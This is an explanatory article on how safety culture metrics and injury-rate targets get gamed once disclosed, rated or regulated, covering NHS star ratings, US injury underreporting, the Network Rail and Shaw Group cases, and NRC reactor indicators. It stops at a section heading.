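# Gaming of safety culture metrics once they are disclosed, rated or regulated

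## What safety culture metrics are and how stakes change them

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and beliefs that shape how people in an organization notice, report and act on risks. One sign of it in a hospital is whether a nurse tells anyone about a wrong dose that she caught in time. Organizations measure safety culture to find weak spots, track change and compare their scores with their peers' (benchmarking), and some measure it because a regulator or accreditor requires them to. They usually use staff questionnaires, counts of reported incidents, and statements about their own practices. When an outside body publishes the results, ranks organizations by them or attaches a penalty to them, people gain a reason to raise the score, and there are often easier ways to do that than making the work safer. Gaming means raising the score without improving what it is meant to measure.

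The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group introduced the term "safety culture" in response to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Other dangerous industries adopted it, followed by health care. Ellis, Falkland and colleagues (2023), in *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare*, trace the most common definition to Britain's Health and Safety Commission. In 1993 the commission described safety culture as the product of the values, attitudes, competencies and behavior that determine how committed an organization is to its safety programs and how well it runs them. Researchers have proposed more than 50 definitions and developed at least 220 questionnaires across industries. Many researchers distinguish culture from safety climate, which is what staff perceive at a given moment. Strictly speaking, a questionnaire measures climate, but much of the literature uses the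 two terms interchangeably.

### Surveys, counts and attestations

An indicator is any number or yes/no answer that stands for safety culture or safety performance. Most indicators in use are survey results, behavioral counts or attestations.

A culture survey is a questionnaire that asks staff about safety where they work. One of the most widely used comes from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body. Its *Hospital Survey Version 2.0* has 40 items on ten topics, including teamwork, staffing and how a unit responds to error. A typical item is "In this unit, staff feel like their mistakes are held against them." Staff choose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Disagreeing with this item counts as a positive answer because the item is worded negatively. AHRQ recommends using the percentage of positive answers as the score.

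Behavioral indicators are counts of what people do. The AHRQ questionnaire includes one: "In the past 12 months, how many patient safety events have you reported?" The answer choices range from none to 11 or more. Other counts come from an organization's records, such as the injuries in a site's log or the near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) in a hospital's reporting system.

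An attestation is an organization's own formal statement that it meets a requirement. In the *Patient Safety Structural Measure*, a form from the US public health agency CDC, hospitals answer yes or no to 25 statements. One is that the hospital has a confidential system for staff to report safety events, near misses and unsafe conditions, and that people who report hear back. Another is that the hospital regularly runs a culture survey, shares the results with its board and staff, and uses them to reduce harm. A hospital can truthfully say yes to this second statement even if its staff gave very poor answers in the survey.

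All of these have begun to reach companies that develop AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats culture as one component of risk governance at such companies. It singles out "speak-up culture", meaning that employees are not afraid to raise concerns. The reasoning is that senior managers make the major decisions on risk, while people several levels below them create the risks and see them first.

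### What an organization can lose

The same indicator can carry very different stakes. A disclosed result is published, a rated result also gets a grade or rank, and a regulated result is one that a regulator or accreditor acts on.

With disclosure alone, a low scorer risks only its reputation. The hospital attestation is close to a pure case of this. Hospitals earn between zero and five points, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public health insurance programs, scheduled the first scores for publication in the fall of 2026. A hospital that answers no to everything pays no penalty, according to CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions For Patient Safety Structural Measure* (2026). But hospitals that do not submit their quality data lose a quarter of that year's increase in payment rates, as CMS (2026) explained in a July fact sheet.

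A rating puts an organization's standing among its peers at risk, and it depends on a rater's judgment about what counts as evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety policies that AI companies publish. It gave xAI, the developer of the Grok models, 75% for speak-up culture based on two sentences in the company's policy, one promising anonymous reporting and the other whistleblower protection. xAI got 50% for risk culture, with credit for a plan to survey employees, although the survey was meant to collect their forecasts of AI progress rather than ask whether they dare to report a problem. The raters also said that more detail on whistleblowing would raise the grade. A company could quickly add that detail whether or not anything changed for its staff. This is a prediction from the design of the grade, and nobody has shown that xAI did it.

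Once a regulator acts on a result, an organization can lose money, autonomy or its accreditation, and its managers can lose their jobs. For example, from 2001 the government gave each organization in England's National Health Service (NHS) a yearly star rating that condensed about 50 kinds of targets into one score. The system covered about 600 organizations by the middle of the decade. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that because the ratings were public, managers of poor performers faced "naming and shaming" and a greater risk of dismissal, while the government promised high performers lighter inspection.

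### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law predicts that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is used for control. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it at a conference in Sydney in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which separates several mechanisms behind the effect, gives the original wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the more familiar version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart was describing central banks, which had begun to set targets for the money supply. Each bank had picked the version of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income, but within a few years many of those relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's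 law* (2018), a reposted first-person account, Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed worst in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

Goodhart meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on a few observations, so calling it a "law" overstates the evidence. The account also includes a point missing from the popular version, that whoever sets a target wants to see it met and may not question figures that seem too good.

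Goodhart's law describes how a number stops tracking what it used to track, but the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell argued that the work being measured can suffer too. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the more it attracts "corruption pressures", and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Under pressure to raise it, some departments failed to record complaints, or recorded them only after solving them. The pressure also distorted sentencing. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and thought that many of the confessions were false.

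Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, but his forecast about surveys applies directly to safety culture. Once respondents knew what a survey was for, he expected exaggerated complaints and campaigns to get people to answer in a particular way, something like ballot-box stuffing. The complaints matter because staff with a grievance can push a score down as easily as managers can push it up.

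### Gaming in English health targets

Bevan and Hood used the star ratings to look for such behavior in a large public service. They expected to find three kinds, all familiar from Soviet factories.

Ratchet effects arise when the people who set targets base next year's target on this year's result. A manager who expects to stay in the job then has a reason not to do too well. The English evidence is thin. Bevan and Hood cite one study, which found the pattern in health care cost targets in the 1990s, before the star ratings existed.

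Threshold effects occur when a score changes category or triggers a consequence at a cut-off value. Units below the cut-off work to reach it, while units above it can let their scores fall towards it without penalty. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and their performance rose to that figure and then stopped improving. Some allegedly met the target by moving depots from the countryside into towns, where a short drive reaches more people.

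Output distortion means meeting a target by neglecting work that the target does not cover. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which nobody counted. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

Bevan and Hood also found altered records, which they discuss together with output distortion. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors saw signs that staff had "corrected" response times. Accurate response times tail off unevenly after eight minutes, but the charts of these services showed a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it. Nine hospital organizations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, though some of those cases happened because junior staff followed an incorrect procedure. It seems better to treat falsification separately from output distortion,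 since the eye hospital's figures may have been accurate.

The targets still appear to have reduced long waits. In March 2003 almost no patient in England had reportedly waited more than 12 months for a planned admission, against 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, where governments neither published star ratings nor punished managers over them. A London School of Economics page, *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, quotes the health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, who concluded a decade later that waiting times in England "duly fell, sharply and steadily". The university employed Bevan and wrote the page to show the influence of his research, but the comparison with the other three countries also suggests that the targets worked. The comparison cannot separate the effect of publishing results from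 the effect of punishing managers, because England did both at once.

In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organizations engaged in gaming. They do not offer this as an estimate for the whole service, because nobody audited the figures systematically and most of the evidence surfaced by accident. Given this gap, it matters whether gaming in any later case is documented, meaning that an auditor, a researcher or a witness found it, or only predicted from the incentives, meaning that it may or may not have happened. Where nobody has looked, a lack of documented cases is weak evidence that people are behaving well.

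### Why a culture score rises

Bevan and Hood point out that a central authority that sees only a met target cannot tell how the organization met it. Adapted to safety culture, where the choice of who answers matters a great deal, their argument leaves four reasons for a score to rise:

1. Safety improved.
2. Effort moved to what the score covers and away from what it leaves out.
3. Different people answered, or people changed what they report.
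4. Someone falsified the data.

A safety culture score can rise for several reasons, and only an improvement in safety is the intended one. The others are worth considering whenever an organization's score goes up, and more than one reason can apply at once, as the English waiting times suggest. Some distortions are unintentional. For example, staff turnover or a busy month can change who answers a survey.

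A rise in safety culture scores may not mean that care has improved, even when nobody has gamed the survey. In *How Safety Culture Surveys Influence the Quality and Safety of Healthcare Organisations*, Bethune, Ball and colleagues (2023) report mixed evidence. In some studies scores rose but patient outcomes did not improve, and in others outcomes improved while scores stayed the same. For their own study, they surveyed staff in 15 English health and social care units, had outside facilitators discuss the results with each team, and repeated the survey 12 to 18 months later. The scores hardly changed, but they may not have reflected every effect of the discussions, which staff described in interviews as a safe place to raise problems. Some teams had also changed how they worked.

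Safety culture measures are more exposed to gaming than most because the people being measured supply the data. By contrast, patients could check the waiting times reported by English emergency departments. In 2004/05, official figures showed that 96% of patients spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said the same. Patients don't know whether a nurse feels free to contradict a surgeon. Only the nurse can report that, and the nurse may fear the consequences of a frank answer or want the hospital to look good. Anonymity helps reduce that fear. Surveys are also harder to game than attestations, because a manager would have to sway hundreds of respondents one by one, whereas an attestation needs only one person willing to sign.

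A manager may not need to sway anyone to get a higher score. Results are also distorted when some kinds of staff answer more often than others, which is called selective response. Suppose a hospital has 100 employees, of whom 60 think well of its safety culture and 40 do not. If everyone answers, the score is 60%. If half of the critics stay away, 60 of the 80 answers are positive and the score is 75%, though nobody has changed their mind. The response rate is then 80%, above the 60% that, as Ellis and colleagues note, researchers often treat as the minimum for a reliable result. The method of calculation also affects the score. In one French hospital, a different method raised the worst department's teamwork score by more than 10%.

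Counts of reports are also ambiguous, because they depend on both how many events occur and what share of them people report. If a hospital has 100 errors a year and staff report half of them, the count is 50. If errors fall to 80 and reporting habits stay the same, the count drops to 40. But the count also drops to 40 if errors stay at 100 and staff grow more fearful, so that they report only 40% of them. This is called suppressed reporting, where injuries, errors or concerns occur but people keep them quiet because speaking up has bad consequences for them. If errors instead fall to 80 and staff become more open, reporting three quarters of them, the count rises to 60. A regulator who rewarded low counts would therefore treat the hospital with fearful staff the same as the one with fewer errors, and would mark down the hospital that had improved in both respects.

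## Injury-rate targets and unreported injuries

Like hospital error counts, workplace injury counts fall when fewer people report injuries, as well as when fewer people get hurt. Companies still use them to award bonuses and choose contractors, and regulators use them to decide whom to inspect. Investigators can sometimes check how many injuries went unreported by using other evidence, such as medical records and insurance claims.

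### How the rate works and what depends on it

US employers with more than ten workers must log every recordable injury, unless they belong to certain low-hazard industries. An injury is recordable if it costs the worker time off, restricts their duties, moves them to another job, knocks them unconscious or needs more than first aid. The injury rate adjusts the count for the amount of work done:

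injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

One hundred full-time workers put in about 200,000 hours a year, so the rate is roughly the number of recordable injuries per 100 workers. A building firm with 50 full-time workers logs about 100,000 hours. If three of them have recordable injuries, the firm's rate is 3 × 200,000 ÷ 100,000 = 6. If one of those injuries was a cut that needed stitches, but a clinic closes it with adhesive strips instead, it counts as first aid and the rate drops by a third, to 4, even though the site is just as dangerous.

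The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the main US workplace safety regulator, uses a narrower version of the rate that counts only injuries leading to days off, restricted duties or a job transfer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, describes the consequences of a high rate in *Enhancing OSHA's Records Audit Process Could Improve the Accuracy of Worker Injury* (2009). Each year OSHA collected injury data from about 80,000 worksites in dangerous industries and used it to choose sites for inspection. A high rate could also raise a firm's insurance premiums and lose it contracts, especially in construction.

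Many employers pass this pressure on to their workers. A second GAO report, *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), distinguishes two kinds of incentive program. Rate-based programs reward workers when few of them report injuries, for example with a $100 bonus for a year without any reported injuries. Behavior-based programs reward specific actions, such as pointing out a hazard. GAO estimated from a national survey that 22% of US manufacturers had rate-based programs in 2010 and 14% had behavior-based ones, with some running both. Nearly three quarters of the rate-based programs rewarded workers for reporting no injuries.

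Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose customers had asked for their injury rates ran rate-based incentive programs, compared with 13% of the others. Customers' requests may have led some firms to adopt these programs, but company size could also explain part of the gap, since large manufacturers were more than three times as likely as small ones to have incentive programs.

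### Evidence that workers and employers hide injuries

For its 2009 report, GAO surveyed a representative sample of the physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who specialize in treating workers. Among respondents, 53% said company officials had pressed them to play down injuries or illnesses, and 47% said workers had. More than a third said officials or workers had asked them to treat an injury inadequately to keep it off the log. One described a manager who took an injured worker from clinic to clinic until someone certified that first aid was enough.

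Of the clinicians, 72% thought that incentive programs motivated people to work safely, but more than three quarters thought that the programs sometimes led workers to hide injuries. Among clinicians who had felt pressure from workers, 61% knew of an incentive program at a site whose workers they treated, compared with 41% of those who had felt none. This is only a correlation, and the survey cannot show how many injuries went unrecorded.

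GAO found only six sound US studies of safety incentive programs from 2001 to 2011, and only two examined injury reporting. Neither found an effect, but one had asked nurses in two states how often their colleagues reported injuries, which the nurses may not have known or remembered well. Three of the other studies found that injury rates fell, but could not show how much of the drop came from workers not reporting injuries. The experts GAO interviewed were more worried about rate-based programs, particularly when a whole team loses its prize because one member reports an injury.

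In *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (2013), Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues asked about both rewards and punishments. They gave an anonymous questionnaire to apprentices at three union training programs in and around Chicago and St. Louis, and 1,020 (85%) filled it in. Fewer than half said that people on their current site reported injuries always or most of the time, and over 30% said people rarely or never did.

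On sites that disciplined injured workers or threatened to, 24% of apprentices said that people usually reported injuries, compared with 48% of other apprentices. Only 30% felt that they could report an injury without worrying about their job, compared with 66% of the others. Reporting was somewhat more common on sites that rewarded individuals or crews for low injury counts, and no different on sites that rewarded supervisors.

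This is fairly good evidence against the simplest view, that any prize for a low injury count makes workers hide injuries. But only about 70 apprentices worked under a discipline policy, and all the answers were impressions of what coworkers did. Sites that give prizes may also have better safety management in other ways, which could hide a harmful effect of the prizes. Some apprentices had seen that effect. One described the attitude on crews with incentive programs as "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days," though another thought prizes were the only thing that worked.

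Lipscomb and colleagues also describe a university building project in Colorado where workers and supervisors earned rewards for having few injuries but faced penalties for not reporting an injury. The site recorded many minor injuries and few serious ones, as one would expect if people worked safely and reported honestly.

A more direct check is to compare an employer's log with medical claims. Probst and colleagues did this in *Organizational injury rate underreporting* (2008) for 38 contractors at a large construction site in the northwestern United States. A single insurance program covered the whole site, so the claims showed injuries whether or not a contractor had logged them. The contractors had logged about 3 injuries per 100 workers and left out almost 11 more per 100 that they should have logged. The researchers also surveyed the workers about safety climate. *Why Workers Hesitate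 to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a later study at a Korean semiconductor company, cites the main result that contractors with a poor safety climate left out 81% of eligible injuries, while those with a good one left out 47%.

Probst's method can distinguish a drop in injuries from a drop in reporting when the injuries led to a claim, but it misses workers who paid for their own treatment or got none. The study also suggests that injury rates can mislead most where safety culture is worst, because a firm whose workers are afraid to report injuries may log fewer of them than a more open competitor. However, the study covered only one site and did not test whether bonuses or contracts caused the underreporting.

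OSHA officials were more optimistic. They told GAO that injury rates had fallen because employers had made workplaces safer and fewer Americans worked in manufacturing, and they pointed to similar declines abroad. A consulting firm analyzed OSHA's audits of employers' records and found that over 90% of the cases were accurate. However, these audits were better at catching clerical errors than unreported injuries, because they relied mainly on documents that employers supplied. Inspectors interviewed workers in only about half of the audits, usually about two years after the injuries, when many workers had left.

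Deaths are much harder to hide than other injuries, and the trend in deaths gives some reason to doubt the recorded fall in injuries. The rate of workplace deaths in the United States stopped falling after about 2001, while the recorded rate of nonfatal injuries kept falling. This doesn't prove that employers were hiding injuries, because deaths and minor injuries have different causes and OSHA changed its recording rules in 2002. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a systematic review, concludes that under-reporting is common but that estimates of its size depend on how researchers measure it.

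### Network Rail

Network Rail owns and maintains most of Britain's railway infrastructure. British law required it to report major injuries, such as most broken bones, and lost-time injuries, which stop someone from doing their full normal duties for more than three days. The company calculated its accident frequency rate by adding these injuries to any deaths and dividing by hours worked, so a death counted the same as a bad sprain.

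The rate appeared to improve for years. Then in April 2010 the Office of Rail Regulation noticed that the company was reporting about as many major injuries as lost-time injuries, though less serious injuries are normally more common. The company's chairman, under pressure from the Unite union, asked the rail industry's safety body to investigate. The result, RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011), is one of the most detailed accounts of how a safety target can suppress reporting. (RIDDOR is the set of regulations that requires the reports.)

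#### The incentives

From 2006, Network Rail teams earned certificates for going 100, 200 or 300 days without a reportable injury, and branded fleeces and mugs for reaching 365. In 2007 the company began ranking its 40 maintenance units in a safety league table, and every four weeks the bottom ten had to explain themselves to a director. In 2009/10 a lost-time injury took 50 points off a unit's score, but it could also make an average-sized unit lose its 365-day certificate, worth another 4,300 points. The lowest score that year was 28,400, so the loss was substantial but rarely decisive. When Network Rail recalculated the table without the injury measures, no unit moved more than nine places.

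Managers' safety visits accounted for about 40% of the average score in the table, but many staff assumed that reported injuries had the biggest effect on the ranking. The table had 33 items, and few people at the lower levels understood it. Local managers also had to travel to headquarters in London after a reportable injury. The meetings there seem to have been group discussions of safety, but the managers expected a reprimand, and the journey alone discouraged some of them from reporting.

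Contractors were afraid of losing work. Network Rail had used their injury rates to assess bids and had suspended one large contractor, Carillion, in 2006 for poor safety performance. Many in the industry believed the reason was its high injury rate, and some thought Carillion had suffered for reporting honestly. As much as 80% of contract work went to people on temporary or "zero-hours" contracts, which did not guarantee them work. These workers lost pay if they took time off and could lose future shifts if they were seen as troublemakers.

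#### The methods

Some workers kept working while injured, with colleagues covering for them, or recovered on their days off. Some managers punished people who reported injuries by giving them bad shifts or less overtime. Network Rail or its contractors paid some injured staff to come back on light duties so that no lost-time injury would be recorded. Some contractors had an unwritten policy of not reporting injuries at all, and others moved working hours between projects to make an injury rate look lower.

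The investigators concluded that most of the missing reports were deliberate omissions. Others were missing because some managers did not know that an injury still counted if the worker returned to lighter duties. The investigators found no evidence that directors or senior managers had ordered anyone to hide injuries.

#### How the missing injuries came to light

The ratio of lost-time injuries to major injuries was a sign of under-reporting. When people suppress reports, the less serious injuries tend to disappear from the records first, because a manager can persuade someone to work through a strained back but a broken leg is harder to conceal. The table gives RSSB's ratios, calculated from figures that Network Rail had already partly corrected. Most of the injuries in the maintenance column were to the company's own staff, and most in the projects column were to contractors.

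| Year | Maintenance | Infrastructure projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Late June to mid-December 2010 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The clear decline in the maintenance ratio began after the league table was introduced, so the table may have contributed, but the company was also reorganizing and cutting jobs. Contractors had low ratios from the start.

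To estimate how many injuries were missing, RSSB assumed a true ratio of 2.7 to 3 lost-time injuries for every major one. Applied to the number of major injuries, that ratio implies 500 to 600 more lost-time injuries than were reported over five years, or 37% to 42% of the expected total in these two parts of the company. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed ratio. The recorded ratio in British construction was only about 2, which would give a much lower estimate, although construction firms probably under-report too.

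Stronger evidence comes from what happened after Network Rail reminded staff and contractors what the law required in the summer of 2010. Over the next six months or so, they recorded 801 minor injuries of all kinds, close to the 835 in the same part of the previous year, but the number they classed as lost-time injuries rose from 32 to 82. It is hard to believe that injuries suddenly became so much more severe. More likely, people had been misclassifying them until the reminder.

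The directors had believed the falling rate because they thought their own safety measures had caused it. They had introduced better gloves and banned a type of knife that often caused cuts, which could well have reduced minor injuries more than major ones. The regulator had mentioned the changing ratio between the two in papers for two earlier years without asking for action.

Bonuses seem to have played a smaller part in Network Rail's under-reporting than the company's critics suspected. SHP's *Fear led to Network Rail RIDDOR irregularities* (2011) reports that Unite had attacked the bonuses of seven directors, which depended partly on safety performance. RSSB found only an indirect link between injury rates and bonuses and did not think it had driven the under-reporting. Embarrassment and fear of losing jobs and contracts seem to have been enough to cause it. The investigators held 81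 interviews and ran a confidential reporting line, but neither gave them a representative sample. Some line managers had deliberately kept the notice about the reporting line from their staff.

### The Shaw Group at the Tennessee Valley Authority

In the second case, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government-owned power company, hired a subsidiary of the Shaw Group to maintain and modify three nuclear plants in Alabama and Tennessee. The contract included bonuses for low injury rates. Walter Cardin, the contractor's safety manager, falsified the rates, and the company used the false figures to collect more than $2.5 million in bonuses.

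Cardin left some injuries out of the records and understated others. At the trial, the prosecutor went through 80 unrecorded injuries, including broken bones, torn ligaments and hernias, according to Times Free Press' *Man sentenced in TVA fraud case*. World Nuclear News' *Jail sentence for falsification* dates the offenses to 2004 through 2006. The deception also harmed workers, some of whom testified that they had waited for proper treatment or never got it, according to OHS Insider's *US safety manager gets 78 months jail for fraudulent injury records*.

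TVA's inspector general investigated for six years. Medical records were important evidence because they contradicted Cardin's classifications. After a 12-day trial, a jury convicted him on eight counts of major fraud (Department of Justice, *Federal Jury Convicts Former Shaw Group Safety Manager Of Major Fraud*, 2012). The judge sentenced him to 78 months in prison, including extra time for lying in court when he denied misclassifying injuries on purpose. The companies paid more than twice the value of the bonuses in a civil settlement.

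The case is unusually firm evidence of fraud, because prosecutors had to prove intent to a jury. But it is little help in estimating how often such fraud happens, since few inspectors general can spend six years on one contractor's injury log. The Network Rail case also suggests that much under-reporting involves no falsified documents, because the injured worker never makes a report.

### When publicity improved conduct

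Publishing safety records can also make workplaces safer. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the US financial regulator to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already look up these records on a government website, so the law mainly brought them to investors' attention. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with other American mines that the law did not cover.

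Safety citations at the affected mines fell by 11% relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. The drop in injuries alone would be open to doubt, because mine operators report their own injuries and now had more reason to hide them. The drop in citations is more convincing because government inspectors issue them. Labor productivity also fell by about 0.9%, which makes sense if the mines spent more time on safety and is harder to explain if they only hid injuries. The mines could still have hidden some injuries while becoming safer.

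Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied the press releases that OSHA began to issue in 2009 about employers whose fines exceeded a cut-off, generally around $40,000. Employers just above and just below the cut-off were otherwise similar, so Johnson could compare what happened afterwards at workplaces near each group. A press release led other nearby workplaces in the same industry to commit fewer violations and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement in compliance.

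Here too, the main measure came from inspectors, so an employer could not lower its violation count by discouraging injured workers from reporting, though it might hide a hazard during a visit. The press releases also named employers for breaking rules rather than for having a high injury rate, so hiding injuries would have done little to help a firm avoid being named. Neither study shows that publishing employers' self-reported injury rates would work as well.

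### US rules on incentive schemes

Before 2016, OSHA placed only limited restrictions on rate-based rewards. In 2011 it barred them from its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. Officials in one region told GAO that almost 20% of their participants were violating the new policy. Outside these programs, a worker who lost a bonus for reporting an injury could file a retaliation complaint, but had only 30 days to do so and no guarantee of anonymity.

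In 2016 OSHA issued a rule that required many employers to submit their injury data electronically, and it planned to publish the data. Critics had warned that this would give employers another reason to suppress reports, so OSHA added provisions that prohibited employers from retaliating against workers for reporting injuries and let the agency penalize violators without waiting for a complaint. In explaining the rule, OSHA warned that withholding a bonus because someone had reported an injury could count as retaliation. The rule did not ban incentive programs outright, but many employers worried that their programs that rewarded low injury rates had become illegal.

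OSHA softened its position in an October 2018 memorandum, which allowed rate-based programs as long as employers did not use them to penalize reporting. An employer could withhold a prize after an injury if it had taken adequate steps to make workers feel free to report. When the prize is large, just telling workers to report may not be adequate. OSHA suggested adding rewards for identifying hazards, training workers in their right to report, or measuring their willingness to report. The 2016 prohibition and the 2018 memorandum were both still in effect in 2025, so a US employer could pay a bonus for a low injury rate but could not use the bonus to punish workers for reporting.

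Since 2024, worksites with at least 100 employees in certain dangerous industries have had to send OSHA details of individual injuries, much of which the agency publishes. A culture survey is one way to measure whether workers feel free to report injuries, and under the 2018 memorandum a good result could help an employer defend its bonus scheme. That would give employers a reason to raise the survey score as well as lower the injury rate. This form of gaming has been predicted but not yet documented.

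## Published performance indicators at US nuclear plants

Since 2000, US nuclear plants have reported events such as sudden reactor shutdowns for publication, and poor results lead to more inspections. A shutdown is much harder to hide than an injury such as a worker's strained back. Most disputes have been over whether an event counts, since both sides usually agree that it happened.

### How the Reactor Oversight Process works

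The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects commercial reactors, introduced the Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000. Until then, its staff wrote an overall assessment of each plant every 12 to 24 months, and senior managers kept a "watch list" of plants that worried them. Critics inside and outside the industry found these judgments inconsistent and subjective, so the NRC adopted numerical indicators with fixed consequences.

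According to NRC's *ROP Framework*, plants calculate a set of performance indicators each quarter and send them to the agency. Sixteen are public, and NRC withholds the security results to avoid helping an attacker. The public ones cover events that disrupt operation, the readiness of safety equipment, the barriers around the fuel, emergency drills and radiation exposure. NRC compares each value with its thresholds, gives it a color, and posts the color and the underlying figures on its website. Green means performance is in the expected range, while white, yellow and red mark increasingly poor results. The thresholds below come from NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024).

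| Indicator | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 critical hours | Over 3 | Over 6 | Over 25 |
| Unplanned shutdowns with complications, past four quarters | Over 1 | None | None |
| Unplanned power changes per 7,000 critical hours | Over 6 | None | None |
| Identified coolant leakage, share of the legal limit | Over 50% | Over 100% | None |
| Success rate in emergency drills | Under 90% | Under 70% | None |
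| Key emergency staff who took part in a drill | Under 80% | Under 60% | None |

NRC also inspects every plant and gives each problem it finds one of the same four colors, depending on how much risk the problem adds. It uses a table called the action matrix to decide, from the indicators and findings, how much more inspection a plant gets. A plant with only green results receives just the baseline inspections that all plants receive. One white result brings an extra inspection to check that the company has found and fixed the cause. Yellow and red results bring broader inspections that can take months, and in the worst category NRC can order a shutdown. For 2025, 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the top category and five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

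NRC seldom fines a plant for poor results and generally reserves fines for conduct such as willfully misreporting data or punishing workers who raise safety concerns. But companies pay for the inspectors' time and have reputations to protect. Industry officials quoted in GAO's *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006) said that a single white finding could put a plant in the industry's "bottom quartile", because nearly all findings were green, so companies spent heavily contesting such findings. At the plants GAO examined, NRC took between 24 and more than 200 days to settle the color of a significant finding.

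### Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 critical hours

A scram is a rapid shutdown of a reactor, triggered by automatic equipment or by an operator. Each unplanned scram disturbs the plant and may put demands on its safety systems. The indicator counts them over the previous four quarters and adjusts for how long the reactor ran:

indicator = unplanned scrams × 7,000 ÷ critical hours

A reactor is critical while it sustains a chain reaction, and 7,000 hours is about a year of operation at 80% of capacity. Suppose a reactor was critical for 8,000 hours and had three unplanned scrams. Its indicator is 3 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000 = 2.6, which is green. A fourth scram would raise it to 3.5, which is white. If the reactor had been critical for only 6,500 hours, three scrams would have made the indicator white, because 3 × 7,000 ÷ 6,500 = 3.2.

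The white threshold marks unusual plants rather than dangerous ones. The NRC set it at a value that left about 95% of plants green, judging by their past records. The yellow and red thresholds are the scram rates that, according to risk models, would raise the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core by about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, respectively. The reactor in the example would need 29 scrams in a year to turn red, so in practice only the white threshold matters.

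Some industry representatives objected early on to counting scrams that operators trigger by hand, because an operator who knows that a shutdown will count against the plant might hesitate when a shutdown is the safe choice. This was a prediction, not a report of something an operator had done. NRC tested a replacement indicator for six months and kept the original after finding that the replacement would probably miss some scrams and that fixing this would make it more complicated.

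### Disputes over what counts

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, publishes the detailed counting rules in a guideline it works on with NRC. A plant that is unsure whether an event counts, or disagrees with an inspector about it, can submit a formal question. NRC and industry staff discuss the questions at monthly public meetings, and NRC releases tentative answers before making them final. The answers then guide later cases.

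One indicator has produced far more than its share of these questions. The original version counted scrams in which the plant lost its normal means of removing the heat that reactor fuel keeps giving off after shutdown. Companies and the NRC disagreed repeatedly over what qualified as a loss. The NRC issued two clarifications, and in July 2007 it replaced the indicator with "unplanned scrams with complications".

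The new version uses a flow chart to check six things, including whether the emergency electrical supply had power, whether the main pumps could still feed water to cool the reactor, and whether emergency injection of water started. It covers one year instead of three, so it reflects more recent performance. The NRC tested it on serious events involving scrams from 2003 to mid-2006, and it identified every event for which there was enough information.

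The arguments continued in 2010 with two cases, from the Wolf Creek and Palo Verde plants, over wording that the rules' writers had understood in the same way but never spelled out. As those people retired or moved on, their successors read the text differently. An industry respondent described the problem in NRC's *Consolidated Response to the 2011 Reactor Oversight Process External Survey* (2012) and suggested writing down what the remaining writers remembered.

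In April 2026 the trade association proposed abolishing the indicator. Riti (2026) reports in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* that the indicator accounted for four of the eight formal questions submitted since 2022. The rules also fit some newer reactors badly, because their safety systems work without pumps and can meet the definition of a complication when little is wrong. Riti mainly argues that the indicator is redundant, because the general scram indicator already includes every one of these events and NRC inspectors follow up on each of them.

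The redundancy is less complete than Riti suggests, because the two indicators have different thresholds. A reactor that runs for 8,000 hours and has two complicated scrams scores 1.8 on the general indicator, which is green, but its complications indicator turns white and brings an extra inspection. Without the second indicator, that inspection would happen only if inspectors found a fault serious enough for a white finding. Four questions in about four years is also a modest burden. But NRC acknowledges that it could not tie the complications threshold to a calculated level of risk, which makes a white result harder to defend to a company that disputes it.

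Changes in definition can also make a plant look worse. Industry respondents to the 2011 survey said a recent rise in reported safety system failures came partly from the NRC's new interpretation of the reporting rules. A rise or fall in the national figures may therefore have little to do with safety.

### Ways to stay green

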